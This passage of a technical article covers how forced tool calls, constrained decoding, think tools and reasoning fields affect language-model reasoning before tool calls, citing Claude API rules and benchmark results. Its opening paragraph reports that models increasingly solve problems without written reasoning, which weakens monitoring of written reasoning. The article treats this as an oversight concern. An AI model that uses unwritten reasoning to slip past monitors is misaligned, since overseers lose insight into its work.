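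Written reasoning also reveals little about work that the model does without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the institute's tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Developers who rely on written reasoning should therefore repeat the swap test on their own agents and check each call directly against the user's request and the agent's permissions.

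## Forcing the call or the reasoning through the API and the output schema

To replace an agent's reasoning, a developer has to control the text before the tool call. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but developers who use a commercial model are limited to the provider's settings. A setting that guarantees a tool call may also remove the reasoning before it.

The rules for Anthropic's Claude models changed a great deal between 2025 and late 2026. The newest models do not let developers force a tool call or a set amount of reasoning. Other providers' rules can differ.

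### What a forced call does to the reasoning

A request to Claude can include a setting called `tool_choice`. With `auto`, the model can call a tool or reply in text, and with `none`, it can't call a tool. The other two values force a call. With `any`, the model must call one of the available tools, and with `tool`, it must call the one the developer names, such as `get_weather`.

Anthropic explained in its 2025 documentation that it enforces both by prefilling the reply. Unlike the Arabic model's opening think tag, this prefill leads straight into a call, so the model writes no reasoning first, even if the prompt explicitly asks for it. Without that reasoning, the call's probability is again $P(c \mid x)$ instead of $P(c \mid x, r)$.

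Forced calls also didn't work with extended thinking, Claude's thinking mode at the time. Anthropic described the two as incompatible, and a request that combined them returned an error. This is probably because a reply with extended thinking had to start with a thinking block, while a forced reply had to start with a call.

Anthropic added that, according to its testing, forcing a call "should not reduce performance", but it gave no figures and did not describe the tasks. On the same page, it told developers who wanted to keep the reasoning, particularly with its Opus models, to leave the setting on `auto` and ask for the tool in the prompt.

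The claim is plausible when the developer names the tool, because Qi found that short reasoning mainly helped small models choose a function, and here the developer has already chosen it. It is less plausible for `any`, which lets the model choose the function but removes the reasoning that might improve that choice. Both settings also prevent the model from answering without a tool. If a user asks for a joke about the weather, no tool is needed, so a model that must call one will get it wrong.

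### The rules for Claude in late 2026

Anthropic's *Define tools* and Anthropic's *Thinking*, two documentation pages from November 2026, give the current rules:

| Claude models | Prefill by the developer | Forced call | Thinking can be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Only with thinking off | Only with thinking off | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Error | Yes, unless thinking has a manual budget | Yes |
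| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Error | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Error | Yes | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Error | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Error | Error | Only the thinking at the start |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Error | Error | No |

On every model that accepts a forced call, the reply starts with the call and has no thinking block. Developers can therefore skip thinking on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by forcing a call, even though the thinking setting can't turn it off.

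Prefilling was once an ordinary technique. In an example from Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, the developer asks a multiple-choice question, starts the reply with "The answer is (" and limits the model to one more token, so that it returns a single letter. A developer could start a tool choice in much the same way. Claude models from 4.6 on reject any request that ends with an unfinished reply, although the API still prefills replies itself when it forces a call on a model such as Opus 5. The older models that accept a prefill are being retired. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* scheduled Sonnet 4.5, the model in the primer's example, to retire on 30 November 2026.

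According to the same notes, Opus 5.5 rejected forced calls from its launch on 22 September 2026, as Fable 5.1 already did, and Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. As a replacement, Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends the `auto` setting with strict tool use and a prompt that explains when the tool applies. Strict tool use ensures that any call the model makes fits the tool's schema, but unlike forced tool choice, it does not ensure that the model makes a call. Software that assumes every reply contains a call therefore needs a way to handle text-only replies.

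Developers have also lost direct control over the amount of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a manual budget must be at least 1,024 tokens, 32 times the budget that worked best in Qi's main comparison, and it is a target rather than a strict cap. Claude models from 4.7 on reject manual budgets and use adaptive thinking instead. The model determines whether and how much to think on each request, and the developer can only raise or lower a general effort setting. At low effort, Claude may skip thinking on easy requests, whereas with a fixed budget it thought on every request.

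Turning thinking off, where a model allows it, can lead to malformed or missing tool calls. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 then occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, which a parser would miss, and that Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary call if the developer has also requested JSON output. Anthropic doesn't say how often either problem occurs. The API may also turn thinking off for a request, without returning an error, if the developer changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result. The developer can confirm that thinking was on only by checking the reply for thinking blocks.

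Even when Claude thinks, developers never see the original text. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models the API omits it by default. When they return a tool's result, they must send back the thinking blocks unchanged. The swap test is therefore impossible on Claude's own thinking, and anyone who monitors an agent through the summaries depends on the other model to summarize the reasoning accurately.

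OpenAI recommends using GPT-5.5 through its Responses API for anything that involves reasoning, tool calls or several turns. MiniMax had already found that the older Chat Completions format had no way to return earlier reasoning to the model.

### How constrained decoding works

Strict tool use is a form of constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes it as restricting the model's sampling to outputs valid under the schema. Anthropic introduced strict tool use with structured outputs, which *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) dates to 14 November 2025.

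The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text can come next. Take a weather tool whose schema requires `city` and then `units`, and allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" for the units. Ignoring spaces, the arguments can develop like this:

| Written so far | What the grammar allows next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"city":` |
| `{"city":"San Francisco` | More text, or a closing quotation mark |
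| `{"city":"San Francisco","units":"` | `celsius` or `fahrenheit` |
| `{"city":"San Francisco","units":"celsius"` | `}` |

At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If $s$ is the text so far and $A(s)$ is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token $t$ gets the probability

$$P'(t \mid s) = \frac{P(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} P(u \mid s)}.$$

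Suppose the user asks for the temperature in kelvin. At the units field, the model gives "kelvin" a probability of 0.90, "celsius" 0.07 and "fahrenheit" 0.03, where each word is one token. The grammar removes "kelvin", so the probability of "celsius" rises to $0.07/0.10 = 0.70$. The call will now be valid, but it will have the wrong unit whichever word the model picks. Without the constraint, the software would probably have rejected "kelvin", and the model could have tried again or told the user that the unit isn't supported. Constrained decoding prevents invalid calls, but it can replace some of them with valid calls that request the wrong thing, and these are harder to notice.

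The guarantee that a reply will match the schema has exceptions too. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a reply can break off at the token limit, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. The schema also can't set a minimum or maximum for a number, so a request for a 400-day forecast would pass.

### Why the grammar should start after the reasoning

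The first row of the table is the one that matters for reasoning. If the grammar applies from the first token, the reply has to begin with a brace, so the model has nowhere to write "The user means tomorrow, so this needs the forecast tool."

The effect can be large even though the grammar never forbids the right call. Suppose a model starts with a sentence of reasoning in 95% of its replies, and then picks the right tool 90% of the time. In the other 5%, it starts with the JSON and picks the right tool 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

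$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 88.5\%.$$

A grammar that requires a brace first puts every reply in the second group, which lowers accuracy to 60% without changing what the model does after a brace.

The remedy is to leave the grammar off while the model reasons. Until the closing think tag, $A(s)$ contains every token. After the tag, the software turns the grammar on, and the model writes the JSON with its reasoning still in the context. In the example, accuracy would be about 90%, and every call would be valid. The software needs to limit the length of the reasoning, because a model that never writes the closing tag would never reach the constrained part.

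Anthropic's grammars don't apply to thinking, and their state resets between sections of a reply. Strict tool use with `auto` therefore lets Claude think before a call, but a forced call on an older model skips the thinking whether or not the tool is strict.

How much constraining too early lowers scores depends on how much the model would have gained from reasoning. For simple calls the loss is probably only a few points, judging by the Qwen3 models that Song and colleagues ran with an empty think block. It should be larger on tasks in which each call depends on the previous result.

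A grammar that starts after the reasoning could still do some harm, as forced function names seem to have done in Qi's experiment. To separate this harm from the harm of losing the reasoning, a researcher would need to test the same model under three conditions: with the grammar from the first token, with the grammar after the think block, and with reasoning but no grammar. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of losing the reasoning, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of the grammar itself. The researcher should count invalid calls separately from wrong ones, because if a grammar prevented ten parse failures but caused four wrong arguments, the total would show only six fewer errors.

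### A tool for thinking

If the reply has to start with a tool call, the reasoning can still go inside a call. One design gives the model a separate tool that does nothing except hold text. Anthropic published such a "think" tool in March 2025, adapted from the one in tau-bench's standard environment. In outline, it looks like this:

```json
{"name": "think",
 "description": "Write down a thought. This changes nothing.",
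 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"thought": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["thought"]}}
```

An airline agent might look up a booking, call `think` to compare the booking with the refund policy, and then issue or decline the refund. The `think` call fetches no information, but its text stays in the conversation, where it can influence the next call, including the choice of tool. In principle, this works even under the `any` setting, because calling `think` satisfies the requirement to call a tool.

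Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking took place before the model began its reply, when it had not yet seen any tool results. The think tool, which Anthropic intended to fill this gap, let the model stop partway through a task and reason about what it had just found.

Anthropic compared the think tool with extended thinking on tau-bench. On the airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 37.0% of attempts with neither. With the think tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about airline requests, it succeeded in 57.0%. With the tool but not that prompt, it beat the baseline and did about as well as with extended thinking, but stayed well below 57.0%. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% without any special prompt.

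Much of the 20-point airline gain may therefore come from the prompt. Anthropic reports no result for the same examples without the tool, or with extended thinking, so the instructions could have helped regardless of where the model reasoned. The benchmark is also small, so the airline gain amounts to ten tasks, from a set with many known faults, and the retail gain to about three. The improvement persisted on the stricter pass^k measure, which requires up to five successes in a row, and this suggests that the tool made the agent somewhat more consistent.

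The evidence from software engineering is statistically much stronger, though the gain is smaller. Anthropic compared 30 samples on SWE-bench with a version of the tool to 144 without it, and each sample was apparently a complete run of the benchmark. The tool added 1.6 points on average ($p < 0.001$).

These figures also show roughly how much such scores vary by chance. Anthropic reports an effect size of 1.47, which is the gain divided by the standard deviation between runs. The standard deviation is therefore about $1.6/1.47 \approx 1.1$ points, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5. If Anthropic had run each version only once, the version without the tool would have scored higher about one time in seven. Most published comparisons of reasoning before tool calls use one run per version, and many report gaps of about this size.

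Anthropic found no improvement from the tool on tasks that need a single call or several parallel calls, or on tasks with few rules. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' results for thinking modes.

The company later added a note to its announcement recommending extended thinking over the think tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved. Models with adaptive thinking can also reason between tool calls automatically, so they have little need for the tool. The tau-bench figures are evidence that reasoning partway through a task helped one model from early 2025, but they don't justify adding a think tool to a current model.

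### Reasoning fields inside every tool

The other design adds the reasoning to the tool that does the work. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, add a text field named `think` to every function. The software deletes the field before it runs the function, so

$$f'(\mathcal{P}, \text{think}) = f(\mathcal{P}),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the ordinary set of parameters. Complex parameters get reasoning fields of their own. A weather tool's parameters might start as:

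```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "city":  {"type": "string"},
   "units": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["city"]}
```

With one reasoning field for the whole function and another for the city, they become:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "think": {"type": "string"},
   "city": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "think": {"type": "string"},
       "value": {"type": "string"}},
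     "required": ["think", "value"]},
   "units": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["think", "city"]}
```

The model might write "No units given, so leave the default" in the outer `think` field, "The user wrote SF, which means San Francisco" in the inner one, and "San Francisco" as the value. The software then passes on only the city.

A score determines which parameters get their own field:

$$\psi(p) = \sigma\big(\alpha_1\,\text{dep}(p) + \alpha_2\,\text{type}(p) + \alpha_3\,\text{constraint}(p)\big).$$

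The three terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the parameter depends on others, how complex its type is and how strict its validation is. A parameter gets a reasoning field if its score exceeds 0.6. The paper doesn't give the weights $\alpha$. If they are all positive, the score can't fall below 0.5, and it passes 0.6 once the weighted sum exceeds about 0.41. With weights of 1, a moderately strict validation rule would be enough by itself to pass the threshold.

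### Why the order of the fields matters

Wei and colleagues write the probability of a call as

$$P(\mathcal{P}, \text{think} \mid x) = P(\text{think} \mid x)\; P(\mathcal{P} \mid x, \text{think}),$$

leaving out the rest of the context, and conclude that the reasoning comes first and informs the parameters. But this equation is true of any two quantities. One could equally write $P(\mathcal{P} \mid x)\,P(\text{think} \mid x, \mathcal{P})$, in which the parameters come first. What matters is the order in which the model writes the fields, since reasoning that follows `city` comes too late to change it.

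The paper's own version registers the function-level `think` field as optional. Claude's structured outputs put all required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema, so the model would write `city` first and its reasoning last, or leave the reasoning out. The schema above avoids this by making `think` required and listing it first. A required field also doesn't count toward Anthropic's limit of 24 optional parameters across all the strict tools in a request. Twenty strict tools with an optional `think` field each would leave only four.

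Anthropic's grammar doesn't support minimum lengths for text, so without some other check, an empty string in a required field would still satisfy the schema.

In the usual call format, the function's name comes before its arguments, so even a well-placed `think` field comes too late to affect whether the model calls a tool or which one it calls. The field could help the model turn "SF" into "San Francisco", but it could not change `get_weather` to `get_forecast` or prevent a call when no tool fits the request. It might help with a later call, because the text can stay in the conversation. A separate think tool doesn't have this limitation, because the model uses it before choosing another tool.

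### What the reasoning fields added

Wei and colleagues tested seven models on ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 real web services. An attempt passes if it completes the task within ten calls. The scores are averages over three groups of tasks and three runs:

| Model | Standard calls | With reasoning fields | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 29.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7% | 31.2% | 2.5 |
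| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.5% | 42.7% | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.2% | 46.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% | 49.0% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 59.2% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% | 60.3% | 1.9 |

All seven models improved, by several times the reported standard deviation between runs in most cases. The gains are small but unusually consistent.

Both versions included some reasoning before each call, because both ran inside ReAct. The fields added more reasoning, closer to the arguments. They might help more in a system without ReAct, or less with a model that has a thinking mode, but the paper doesn't test either case.

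The two versions were also tuned unequally. Wei and colleagues had a language model refine the descriptions of the `think` fields over five rounds, using feedback from validation examples. The standard version, which had no `think` fields, apparently got no similar tuning of its own descriptions. Some of the two-point gain could therefore come from better instructions about the tools, and they report no version with the same instructions but no reasoning field. They also do not separate the effect of the function-level field from that of the parameter-level ones, or report results with the fields in a different order.

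The method looks much better in a second evaluation, in which GPT-4o compared the parameters from both versions on 1,000 cases per model. It preferred those written with reasoning fields 69.6% of the time and the standard ones 18.2% of the time, with ties in the rest. This large preference is hard to reconcile with the small gain in completed tasks, though perhaps many of the preferred parameters were nicer but made no difference to the outcome. The paper doesn't specify whether the reasoning was removed before GPT-4o saw the parameters. If it wasn't, GPT-4o could tell the two versions apart and may have favored the one with an explanation. The standard version's wins were typically on functions with a single simple parameter, where the extra reasoning only added complexity.

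### Fields that a provider may refuse

Developers risk refusals if they copy these designs to the newest Claude models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed a reasoning, thinking or trace field in a tool's input among the common causes of a refusal in the `reasoning_extraction` category, which covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning outside its thinking blocks. A `think` field could trigger this refusal, and so could a think tool that asks for a running log of the model's reasoning. Anthropic bills for these refusals even if they arrive before any output, and recommends changing the prompt instead of retrying on another model.

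It does allow a field that asks for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a call. The weather tool could have a required `evidence` field, placed before `city`, that asks for the words in the request that identify the place. The model would write "SF" before it wrote "San Francisco". This may preserve some of the benefit, since the model still has to find the relevant words before it fills in the city. Software could also check the field by searching the user's message for the quoted words, which it can't do with free reasoning. A match would confirm that the evidence exists, but not that the model used it.
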